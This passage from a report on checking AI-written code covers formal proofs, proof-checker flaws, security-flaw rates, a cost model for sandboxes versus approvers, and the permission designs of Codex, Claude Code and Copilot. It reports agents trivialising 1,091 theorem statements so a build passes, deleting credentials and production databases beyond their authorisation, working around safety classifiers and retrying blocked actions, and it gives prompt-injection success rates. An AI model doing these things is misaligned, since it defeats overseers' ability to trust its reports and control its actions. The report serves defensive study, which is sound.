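Keel, a replacement for BCF's checker, has been proved correct in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Keel is faster than the original, but it still relies on the C compiler and on the part of the kernel that writes the formula.

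BCF is a research system, and these bugs are not in the standard eBPF verifier. But *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) notes that researchers have also found bugs in the part of the standard verifier that calculates the ranges. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, stopped letting ordinary users load eBPF programs by default, according to a notice cited in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025). This suggests that Ubuntu's developers did not want to rely on the verifier alone against hostile users.

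### WebAssembly validation

WebAssembly is a code format that browsers and some servers can run. Before running a program, the host checks that every instruction receives values of the right type and that every jump and function call has a valid target. This takes only one pass through the code because the format's designers left out features that would make checking difficult, such as jumps to arbitrary addresses.

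A program that passes validation can use only its own block of memory and the functions that the host gives it. If the host provides no function for opening files, the program cannot open any. Validation alone does not ensure all of this, because the host still has to stop any access outside the block while the program runs. A program that passes may also never finish, or may corrupt its own data.

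These guarantees depend on the compiler that translates WebAssembly into machine code. In 2021 the developers of Cranelift, one such compiler, fixed a bug that could have let a valid program access memory outside its block. Like a flaw in Java's applet sandbox, such a bug affects every program that relies on the check, but fixing it once protects them all.

### Proofs written by AI

Few programs came with proofs in the past because people had to write the proofs by hand. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source code specifies. Its first verified version took about three person-years. In 2026, AI agents directed by one expert translated the core of CompCert and its proofs into Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages and other interactions gave technical direction.

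Agents can also write new proofs about existing software. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. Claude then proved that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original data.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to prove a theorem about xv6, a small operating system that people wrote for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. A proof checker called Rocq verifies the proof, so people have to read the theorem but not the proof.

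The theorem specifies what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. If the user types `echo hello world`, for example, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also covers xv6's own sandbox, where an unknown program cannot damage the kernel or change any files except those already open when it started.

A proof about a sandbox may be worth more than a proof about a single program, because it covers every program that runs in the sandbox, including programs nobody can prove anything about. But this theorem does not yet rule out one program leaking data to another, and xv6 is tiny compared with the software in an ordinary sandbox, such as Linux or a hypervisor.

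### Proving the right statement

A proof covers only the property it states. The theorem about zlib would also be true of a compressor that left the data unchanged, as long as the decompressor did too. The new library also passed zlib's existing tests, which makes such a mistake unlikely. The theorem does not cover opening a damaged or malicious file that the compressor never produced.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a Claude agent's attack on this library with about 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found that a 156-byte archive with a listed file size of several exabytes would crash the program. The code that reads archives had no proofs. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

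An AI system can also state a theorem incorrectly and then prove the incorrect version. During the CompCert translation, the first audit found 1,091 theorems whose statements the agents had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove and gives no information about the compiler. The project had still built without errors. Wang and colleagues caught the problem because they had other agents compare each translated statement with the original.

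Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, looked for similar problems in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming problems with an existing method, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions to one set. But 94.7% of the accepted solutions did not specify what the result should be, so the verifier had checked little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification. The researchers note that a solution without such a reference can still contain a meaningful proof.

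Their own system requires the reference, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. A specification can be too weak to exclude wrong answers. For instance, if the task is to find the largest number in a list but the specification only requires a result of at least zero, a program that always returns 0 will pass.

Finding a proof is becoming easier than deciding what to prove. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that verified 725 of the 782 programs in an established benchmark. Someone still has to choose the specification, and de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program, then proving that the fast version gives the same results. This works well for a compressor, but "delete the old jobs" has no such reference program because the correct result depends on what the user meant.

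Proofs therefore make most sense for code that many people will use for years, such as a compiler or a sandbox. For a command that an agent runs once, writing down exactly what it may do would usually take longer than running it in isolation.

### Trusting the compiler and the proof checker

A proof about source code might not apply to the program that actually runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker could proceed in three steps:

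1. Change the compiler so that it recognises the source code of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and adds a secret password to the compiled version.
2. Change the compiler again so that it also recognises its own source code and adds both changes to any new compiler it produces.
3. Compile the compiler once, and then remove both changes from its source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but the existing compiler still adds the secret password to `login` and copies both changes into each new compiler. Cohen wrote that nobody knew whether such a compiler existed. But *Trojan horses* (LeFebvre, 1985) quotes Thompson describing "the actual bug that I planted in the compiler". Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his conclusion that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

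A correct proof about the source code of `login` would not reveal the secret password. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid this problem by proving their theorem about the compiled bytes of xv6, so they do not have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust Rocq and their description of the hardware. Proofs are still useful despite Thompson's argument, but someone has to identify everything a proof relies on.

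Proof checkers have bugs too. On 22 July 2026, the Lean project fixed a flaw in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, that could let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits the discovery to a researcher working with GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, the project fixed a second flaw, which worked even against the method the project recommends for checking suspicious proofs, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). A separate checker called nanoda did not have this second flaw, but the researcher who found the flaw showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda.

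*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a third way to make Lean accept a false proof. One of Lean's functions gave a different result when compiled than its logical definition specified, and the firm could use that contradiction to "prove" anything. The kernel was not at fault. A reader could detect the trick by having Lean list the proof's assumptions, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

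An honest author is unlikely to run into such flaws, but they matter when the author may be hostile or when an agent tries whatever might get its proof accepted. A Lean file can also run code while Lean is checking it, so anyone who receives a proof from an untrusted source should check it in a sandbox.

### How often AI-written code has security flaws

Almost all AI-written code reaches users without a proof, so it matters how often that code contains security flaws. Measured rates vary widely, mainly because researchers choose different tasks and look for flaws in different ways.

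*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe that found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files labelled as written by AI. This is the lowest figure, and it comes from code that people had published. The paper also cites Wessling's finding that 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests.

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, report flaws in 55.8% of 3,500 model answers to security-critical requests. They founded the company that made the detection tool, and they tested older or smaller models such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. In a smaller test, their tool flagged 64.8% of the programs, while six established tools together flagged only 7.6%. Either their tool reports too many flaws or standard scanners miss most flaws, in which case the 12.1% figure for published files is too low.

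Newer agents also do badly on hard cases. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 programming tasks built from 150 known vulnerabilities. The instructions describe what the code should do without mentioning security. Six leading agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1%.

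The researchers chose difficult vulnerabilities, so this result does not mean that three-quarters of AI-written code is insecure. It also does not show that AI systems write less secure code than people. Every task comes from a project whose original code had the flaw, so the original developers would have failed all of them.

The code already in a project strongly affects whether an agent's new code is secure. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave five agents the same tasks in two versions of real C and C++ projects. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety checks in one version and lacked them in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that built successfully and avoided the flaw in 91% of attempts with the secure version and 42% with the insecure one. The average drop across the five agents was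 35.4 percentage points. Telling agents not to copy bugs from existing code reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

There were only 20 pairs of tasks, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but every agent did worse with the insecure version. If one agent adds a flaw to the code, another agent could later copy it.

### Why a harmless run in isolation is weak evidence

Most of these flaws do nothing harmful until someone exploits them. Wu, Ge and colleagues give the example of a program that imports documents. It handles ordinary archives correctly, but a specially made archive can make it write files outside its folder. If testers used only ordinary archives, the program could run in a sandbox for a year without doing harm.

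A program with a security flaw may behave the same inside a sandbox and outside it, unlike malware that hides when it detects a sandbox. Once in service, however, the program receives input from strangers and has access that the sandbox blocked.

Suppose an agent writes a customer search page that inserts whatever the visitor types directly into a database command. In the sandbox, the database contains ten invented customers, and the tester searches for "Smith". After deployment, the database contains a million real customers, and an attacker can type text that the database treats as a command to return every record. The attacker gets the records through the page's own legitimate access to the database.

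Other conditions change too. Two customers may try to buy the last ticket at the same moment, or a disk may fill up after six months.

### Ranking the weaker evidence

Without a proof, the operator has to rely on weaker evidence. No study has compared the main kinds of evidence on the same code, so any ranking must be based on what each kind can reveal. For ordinary mistakes, a reasonable order from strongest to weakest is gradual release, independent review, tests and origin records.

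Gradual release means giving a new program a small share of the real work first and increasing the share if nothing goes wrong. It ranks first because it tests the program with real data and real users, while a failure affects only a few users. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new program. If the first 10,000 requests cause no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.03%. At full scale, that could still mean 300 failures a day, so the operator has reason to increase the share in steps.

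This calculation assumes that the early requests resemble the later ones and that someone would notice a failure. Neither assumption is likely to hold for an attack. An attacker may wait until the program is handling all requests, and copying a database leaves the original intact, so the theft may go unnoticed. Gradual release therefore gives weaker evidence of safety against attacks than review or security tests do.

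Independent review can find a flaw before anyone exploits it. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review flawed code that the agents had written, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Blain and Noiseux found a similar rate, 78.7%, with older models. Models can often recognize flaws that they fail to avoid while writing, so a separate review is worthwhile. But both experiments used only flawed code, so they do not show how often the models would wrongly report flaws in sound code.

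Tests are good at showing that a program does its job, but passing them is weak evidence that it is secure, as the gap between working code and secure code in the benchmark by Wu, Ge and colleagues shows. Tests that carry out known attacks are more useful for judging security. A successful attack proves that the program has a flaw, but a program that withstands every attack may still have flaws that nobody thought to test for.

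Origin records document which source code, tools and computers produced a program. They can reveal that someone replaced the program after its review, and they help an operator find every program that includes a faulty library. They rank last because, like code signatures, they give almost no direct information about how a program behaves. For example, a record could correctly show that an agent wrote the customer search page on a particular day and that nobody has changed it since, even though the page exposes the database.

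An operator can also grant access gradually. The payment program could first work with a copy of the customer database, then read the real one, and only later change it. Some limits can be permanent. If the document importer never needs to write outside one folder, the operating system can keep enforcing that limit after deployment. A malicious archive that gets past every test and review can then damage only the files in that folder.

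## When do the expected costs favour isolation, and when judgement?

Operators rarely have proof that code is safe, so they must weigh the drawbacks of isolating it against the harm it might do. The balance depends on how often agents attempt something harmful, how often an approver misses it, and how much of the damage a sandbox would prevent.

### The formula

The calculation uses five quantities:

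- *q* is the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are harmful.
- *m* is the approver's miss rate.
- *D* is the average damage from a harmful action that runs with ordinary access.
- *d* is the average damage from the same action in a sandbox.
- *k* is the extra cost of isolation per action. It includes setting up and maintaining the sandbox, delays, and the value of work that the agent can't finish because of the limits.

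| Policy | Expected damage per action |
|---|---|
| No protection | *qD* |
| Approver alone | *qmD* |
| Isolation alone | *qd* |
| Both | *qmd* |

Adding isolation to an approver reduces the expected damage from *qmD* to *qmd*. Isolation therefore pays when *k* < *qm*(*D* − *d*).

Other costs aside, isolation alone does better than an approver alone when *qd* < *qmD*. Dividing both sides by *qD* gives *d*/*D* < *m*. If an approver misses 17% of harmful actions, a sandbox does better only if it prevents more than 83% of the damage. The base rate *q* cancels out, so an operator can make this comparison without knowing how often agents do harm.

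The ratio *d*/*D* varies with the type of harm. It is 1 when an agent deletes source code from a folder it may write to, because the sandbox prevents none of that damage. It is close to 0 for the theft of SSH keys stored outside the sandbox. Escapes also set a minimum, so if 2% of harmful actions escape the sandbox and do their full damage, *d*/*D* is at least 2%.

Adding an approver to a sandbox reduces the expected damage from *qd* to *qmd*, so it is worth doing when the approver costs less than *q*(1 − *m*)*d* per action.

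### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, except that the miss rate of 17% and the false-block rate of 0.4% are the ones Anthropic reported for auto mode in March 2026. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and one in 1,000 is harmful:

1. The approver misses about 1.7 of the ten harmful actions on average and stops 8.3. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones.
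2. Only 8.3 of its 48 or so blocks are correct, or about 17%. This matches the miss rate by coincidence.
3. The chance that it catches all ten harmful actions is 0.83^10, or about 16%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore about 84%.

If isolation would reduce the average damage by $10,000, it is worth 0.001 × 0.17 × $10,000 = $1.70 per action, or $17,000 for the whole set. The 40 false blocks matter much less, since each usually requires one retry.

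Isolation would probably cost less than $1.70 per action. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends ten hours on the sandbox, which adds 10 cents per action. Suppose also that a task takes 50 actions and that each failed task wastes $20. In the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, strict limits lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points on tasks that remained possible. That drop would cost $1.48 per task, or about 3 cents per action. If a task normally uses 50 cents of model time, even the largest cost increase in the experiment, 167%, would add less than 2 cents per action. Together, these costs come to about 15 cents per action.

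Maintenance could take much longer than ten hours. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because every new capability needs configuring. Even 100 hours would raise the cost to only about $1.05 per action.

### Other base rates and miss rates

The next table shows the highest cost per action at which isolation is still worthwhile, again assuming it would reduce the average damage by $10,000. The miss rates are those of auto mode in Apollo's retest (7%), in Anthropic's March test (17%) and on AmPermBench's deliberately ambiguous requests (81%).

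| Harmful actions | *m* = 7% | *m* = 17% | *m* = 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $7.00 | $17.00 | $81.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.70 | $1.70 | $8.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.07 | $0.17 | $0.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.007 | $0.017 | $0.081 |

If isolation costs 15 cents, it saves money in every case in the top two rows and in none in the bottom row. With a miss rate of 17%, it breaks even when about one action in 11,000 is harmful.

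The base rate also affects how reliable the approver seems to its users. With the same error rates, about 68% of its blocks are correct if one action in 100 is harmful, but only 2% if one in 10,000 is. Users would then see about 48 false alarms for every correct block, and many might turn the approver off.

### Risk over many actions

If each action is independently harmful with probability *q*, the chance of at least one miss in *N* actions is 1 − (1 − *qm*)^*N*. With the example's rates, this is 16% after 1,000 actions, 50% after about 4,100 and 82% after 10,000. The last figure is slightly below 84% because the number of harmful actions now varies around ten.

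Claude Code takes about ten actions per prompt on average, so 4,100 actions is about 400 prompts, which many developers could send in a few weeks. Halving the approver's miss rate would only double the number of actions before a miss becomes more likely than not, whereas a sandbox limits the damage from each miss.

### What is known about the base rate

Agents show high rates of harmful behaviour in benchmarks, partly because the designers include temptations. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 500 ordinary requests and recorded when the agents did more than the user had authorised. One request was to tidy a folder that contained some junk and `.env.old`, the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials.

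Between 0.2% and 27.7% of runs included an unauthorised action, depending on the model and the agent harness it ran in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with the approval checks off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. The base rate of unauthorised actions therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. A more cautious harness does not necessarily get less done, since OpenHands completed at least as many tasks as the others.

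Agents also took unauthorised actions less often when their instructions stated what they were allowed to do. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues removed that passage from the instructions, and the share of runs with an unauthorised action rose from 0.0% to 17.1% for one model, GLM-4.6. The effect was only 2.6 percentage points in the full benchmark, which also varied other features of the requests.

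None of these percentages can be used as *q* in the formula. Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent would break more limits in it than a scripted cautious one, so every scenario gave the agent a way to break limits. They also counted runs, each containing many actions. When a person rechecked a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of those flagged were false alarms. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but it adapts its scenarios to provoke such behaviour.

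Serious harm is much rarer in records of real work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to examine 20,574 sessions that developers had made public, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In about 90% of these, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. The damage was easy to reverse in another 1,361 and hard to reverse in 11.

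Tang and colleagues cite a study that recorded more than 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or about 59 per session. At that rate, their own sessions would contain very roughly 1.2 million actions. About one action in 900 would have done some damage, and one in 110,000 damage that was hard to reverse.

These rates are closer to *qm* than to *q*, because they count harm that occurred despite whatever checks the developers used. If a sandbox would have reduced the damage by $10,000 in each of the 11 worst cases, it would have been worth about 9 cents per action, less than the 15 cents estimated above. At $100,000 each, it would have been worth about 90 cents. Whether isolation is worth its cost therefore depends heavily on the size of rare losses, which the study did not measure in money.

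The count of 11 is uncertain. The model's severity ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of a sample. The study also missed harm that nobody mentioned in the conversation, such as a leaked password that the developer never noticed.

A sandbox would not have prevented most of the damage that Tang and colleagues found. About three-quarters of it affected the code or task the agent was working on, which the agent must usually be allowed to change. But five of the 11 worst cases affected systems outside the project, where limiting network access and withholding credentials could have helped. So *D* − *d* may be close to zero for common harms and large for some rare ones.

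*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, 67 of which involved coding agents. Among the 72 incidents that happened in real use, the most common harm was data loss (32), followed by disclosure of data and breaches of containment (10 each). The catalogue can't provide a base rate because nobody knows how many harmless actions took place alongside these incidents.

AI companies have published rates for a narrower type of behaviour, in which models evade controls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. Anthropic gives the same limit for similar behaviour by Claude Opus 5. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitoring of tens of millions of internal coding sessions produced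 about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. These rates don't cover mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder, so the base rate for all harm could be much higher.

On the available evidence, the base rate for serious harm could be anywhere from about one action in 1,000 to one in 100,000 or lower. The rate also varies by model. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the older of two models caused harm more than twice as often as the newer one on the same tasks.

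### Misses that are not independent

The 84% figure assumes that the approver judges each harmful action independently. Suppose instead that all ten are the same command and the approver always judges it the same way. The operator then has a 17% chance of ten losses and an 83% chance of none, whereas one or two losses were likely before. The expected number of misses is still 1.7, so isolation is still worth $1.70 per action.

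Real misses probably fall between these two cases. Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections cluster within projects. After a session with an objection, the chance of one in the next session was 52%, compared with 34% otherwise.

Retries can also raise the chance that a harmful action runs. Auto mode prompts the user after three blocks in a row. If an agent tried three different ways to do the same harmful thing, and the approver independently had a 17% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one would run is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, but agents don't always comply. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that often kept trying where earlier models would have stopped. Each of its steps could look acceptable and still lead to a result nobody would have approved.

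### An attacker who searches

For accidents, *q* and *m* are averages over ordinary work, but an attacker can look for a case where both are high. The phishing prompt from Anthropic's exercise worked in 24 of 25 runs, so anyone who pasted it in had about a 96% chance of triggering a harmful action.

Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. This is less than the 9.5% that 100 independent attempts would give, so some targets probably resist every attempt. An operator who expects attacks should use the 5% to 6% rate rather than the rate for a single attempt.

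A search can also find weaknesses in the sandbox, which raises *d*. In the uploads from Claude Cowork, for example, the attacker used an address that the sandbox allowed.

### An uncertain base rate

Suppose an operator thinks that *q* is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The formula uses the average of the two rates, about one in 2,000, which makes isolation worth 86 cents per action in the example. Choosing one in 10,000 as a natural compromise would put the value at only 17 cents. When the estimates are this far apart, the higher one largely determines the result, so an operator who can't rule out a high base rate should act much as if it were likely.

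The miss rate is also uncertain, but less so. The 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's 17% is roughly 9% to 30%, so isolation is worth between $0.90 and $3.00 per action if *q* is one in 1,000.

### Rare losses that dominate the average

The losses behind an average of $10,000 can vary widely. For example, if a sandbox would save $100 on each of nine harmful actions and $99,100 on the tenth, the average saving would be $10,000, but 99% of the total would come from the tenth action.

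The value of isolation then depends heavily on whether the approver catches that action. If it misses actions of that kind half the time and the others 17% of the time, its average miss rate is about 20%, but isolation is worth about $5 per action. If it misses the expensive kind only 5% of the time, isolation is worth about 50 cents per action. A more accurate formula would calculate *qm*(*D* − *d*) separately for each type of harm and add up the results, but nobody has published the figures this would require.

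Large losses can also be too rare to appear in an operator's own records. A loss of $1 million that occurs once in a million actions adds $1 to the expected cost of every action, but an operator has a 90% chance of seeing no such loss in the first 100,000 actions.

Qu and colleagues cite two irreversible losses. An agent from Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and in 2026 an agent in Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored beside it. A sandbox could have prevented such losses only by keeping the agent from reaching the database.

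Expected cost may also be the wrong measure for losses this large. A small company might survive 100 losses of $10,000 over several years but go bankrupt after a single loss of $1 million. It therefore has good reason to pay more for isolation than the formula suggests, much as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected losses.

### The case for a fixed rule

Suppose a company isolates all code, and a developer wants to run one script outside the sandbox because it looks safe. Doing so saves *k* but adds an expected loss of *s*(*D* − *d*), where *s* is the chance that code which looks this safe is harmful.

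In the worked example, the approver allows about 9,952 actions, of which 1.7 are harmful. If the developer judges as well as that approver, *s* is about one in 5,900. So even though the developer is almost certainly right that this script is harmless, the exception has an expected cost of about $1.70 and saves only 15 cents.

This argument justifies a fixed rule by its consequences. It resembles rule consequentialism, the view in moral philosophy that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Critics of that view ask why anyone should follow a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. The developer does not know this, because their judgement is sometimes wrong, and the harm from its errors can outweigh the benefit of the exceptions.

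The argument for isolation is stronger if attackers can disguise harmful code as the kind that gets an exception. If that raised *s* tenfold, the expected cost of the same exception would be $17.

The people and systems that ask for exceptions also have reasons to underestimate the risk. Trębacz and colleagues observe that an agent optimised to complete its task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A developer benefits from an exception immediately, while the company or its customers may bear the loss. Anthropic concludes that administrators should set an "absolute and always-on" boundary for users who lack the expertise to judge an exception.

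Judging each case also takes time. People in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At $100 an hour, that costs 22 cents, more than the 15 cents that a correct exception would save. A model can judge for much less, so this objection applies only to asking people.

The argument allows for some exceptions. A developer who wrote a script yesterday and knows exactly what it does may be wrong about it only once in a million times. Running the script without isolation then has an expected loss of 1 cent, which is less than the cost of isolating it.

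### The case against a fixed rule

People may evade a rule that they find too burdensome. Suppose a harmful action does $10,000 of damage outside any sandbox. A strict sandbox reduces this to $500, but its users do 40% of their work outside it. The average damage from a harmful action is then 0.6 × $500 + 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,300. A looser sandbox allows $2,000 of damage, but its users do only 5% of their work outside it, so the average is lower, at $2,400.

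These numbers are invented, but OpenAI has seen such evasion. According to Trębacz and colleagues, some Codex users get frustrated with its limits and switch to full access, which removes the sandbox. OpenAI's automatic reviewer reduces interruptions from 720 to three in a typical 10,000 actions. This is perhaps the best argument for combining isolation with judgement, because the reviewer removes most of the reason to turn the sandbox off, and 93% of actions still run inside it.

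However, the remaining 7% of actions may be riskier than average. An agent usually has to leave the sandbox to change a remote system or send data, and those actions are among the hardest to reverse. The reviewer's miss rate therefore matters more than it would if the reviewer checked a random 7% of actions.

Always isolating code can also prevent useful work. The estimate of 15 cents leaves out tasks that isolation makes impossible, such as seven of the 89 in the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues. If an agent has to update a live service, a sandbox that blocks access to the service stops it from doing the task, and one that allows access can't prevent a bad update. Blocking access costs the operator the full value of the task, perhaps thousands of dollars. Judgement is the better protection for such tasks, and the operator can improve it by having someone review the update or by releasing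 it gradually.

The third objection is that isolating everything spends effort on actions that could do little harm. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of about a million tool calls on a scale from 1, for no consequences, to 10, for substantial harm. Automated checks on whether systems were running averaged 1.1, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. If an operator could identify the dangerous calls perfectly and without effort, isolating only those would save nearly all the effort of isolating everything.

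Nobody can identify risky actions perfectly. Running `make clean` looks routine, even in a project where it deletes the source code. Isolating only the actions judged risky therefore lets through the same kinds of dangerous actions that an approver misses.

How much such sorting could save depends on what makes up *k*. Most of the estimated 15 cents was the engineer's time, which the company has to pay for even if it isolates only a few actions. Once the sandbox exists, running another test in it adds milliseconds, so exempting that test saves almost nothing. Careful judgement is most likely to be worth its cost for tasks that fail inside the sandbox, because an exemption can let the whole task succeed.

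## How do current tools and official guidance combine the two?

OpenAI's Codex isolates shell commands by default and uses judgement when a command needs more than the sandbox allows. In Claude Code, a model judges most commands, and the sandbox is a separate setting that the user has to turn on. The table compares their usual starting settings on a developer's own computer. The Codex column follows OpenAI's *Permissions* as of September 2026, and the Claude Code column follows Anthropic's documentation from late 2026.

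| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of shell commands | On | Off |
| Network access for shell commands | Off | Same as the user's |
| Commands an approver judges | Those that need to leave the sandbox | Most that do more than read |
| Usual approver | The user | A model |

### Codex and its reviewer

According to OpenAI, commands in Codex can by default read files almost anywhere on the computer but write only in the project folder. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that even there, the version history in `.git` and the agent's own settings in `.codex` and `.agents` are read-only. The agent can still search the web with network access off, because OpenAI supplies results from its own index. This reduces the agent's exposure to planted instructions, although an indexed page can contain them too.

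When a command needs more access, Codex asks the user for approval, but the user can hand these decisions to a reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a second Codex agent with a narrower job. It receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their output. It can also inspect files itself, though it rarely does. The reviewer therefore has information that auto mode's classifier lacks, but an attacker's text can reach the reviewer through the tool output.

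The reviewer assesses an action's risk and how clearly the user authorised it. It refuses critical-risk actions. It allows low- and medium-risk actions if the policy permits them, and high-risk actions only if the user has authorised them clearly enough and no rule forbids them. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action does not run.

After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn, which limits how long it can keep trying variations. The user can overrule a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer can refuse it again.

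If the reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox instead of making the reviewer more permissive. For example, a developer could add a scratch folder that commands may write to. OpenAI also recommends narrow standing rules, such as one for `cargo test`, over broad ones that cover every `python` command.

OpenAI's internal setup is stricter than the one it gives customers. OpenAI requires Codex to stay in a sandbox mode, turns the reviewer on, allows connections to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Customers can choose full access, which removes both the sandbox and the approvals. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, calls training and alignment the foundation of OpenAI's approach and the sandbox an additional layer.

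Some older advice about Codex no longer applies. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI removed `--full-auto`, which ran the agent without prompts but kept the sandbox, and retired the `untrusted` policy, which let only known-safe read operations run without asking.

### Claude Code's separate sandbox

Auto mode is now the usual starting mode on every plan, but organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in manual mode. Automated runs with no mode set also start in manual mode, and they refuse any action that would need approval unless the operator has arranged for it.

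Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that the sandbox, once on, covers shell commands and every process they start. It does not cover Claude's file-editing tools, hooks or MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data). An agent that cannot reach a database from the shell could therefore still change it through an MCP server.

Auto mode and the sandbox can also work together. A command in the sandbox starts without network access, and the agent lists the addresses it needs. The classifier reviews the command and the list together. If it approves, Claude Code opens those addresses for that command only. This helps with the problem Wang and Zheng raised, because an installation can have network access without the tests that follow having it too.

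In the version described in Anthropic's *Sandboxing* (May 2026), Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without isolation if its sandbox could not start. The agent could also ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. Administrators could disable both behaviours, and organisations that rely on the sandbox should check these settings.

### Copilot and other agents

Isolation varies widely between agents, and *Harness Engineering* found none in OpenCode. Approval varies too. In October, GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in Copilot, offering another way to divide decisions between a model and a person. When Copilot asks to run a command, use a file path or open a web address, a model approves the request if it is clearly safe and otherwise passes it to the user. Users can select this mode, manual approval or a mode that allows everything. Company administrators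 can choose the starting mode and block the others.

In Claude Code, by contrast, a refusal normally goes back to the agent. Copilot's method gives people fewer prompts, and the remaining ones should deserve more attention. But people may still not be careful enough, since participants in Yan's study often approved overreaching actions that a model had correctly referred to them.

### NVIDIA's four tiers

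NVIDIA recommends dividing an agent's actions into four tiers:

1. The organisation forbids access to critical files outside the project folder, and no user can override this.
2. The agent can read and write freely in the project folder, except for its configuration files.
3. The organisation permits specific operations outside the folder that the work requires, such as reading the single key `~/.ssh/gitlab-key`.
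4. The system refuses everything else unless the user approves that particular action.

Under this scheme, the operator makes most decisions in advance. Nobody has to judge ordinary work inside the project folder, only unexpected cases. The first tier protects against a user who approves something without reading it, because approval has no effect there.

An organisation can forbid some actions in Claude Code with deny rules, which apply even when the user has turned off other checks. Some of these rules match only the text of a command, but NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the limits.

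NVIDIA also advises against saving approvals in the fourth tier. Suppose that on Monday a user lets an agent add a harmless shortcut to `~/.zshrc`, the shell's start-up file. On Thursday, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and adds a line that uploads the user's keys. If the system had saved Monday's approval as permission for all later edits to that file, it would allow Thursday's change without asking, even though the user had reviewed only the shortcut.

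When a tool asks for approval every time, people pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. NVIDIA's solution is to put predictable needs in the third tier, so that fresh approvals are rare. Permissions in that tier last, so they should be narrow. For example, permission to read one key is much safer than permission to run any Python command.

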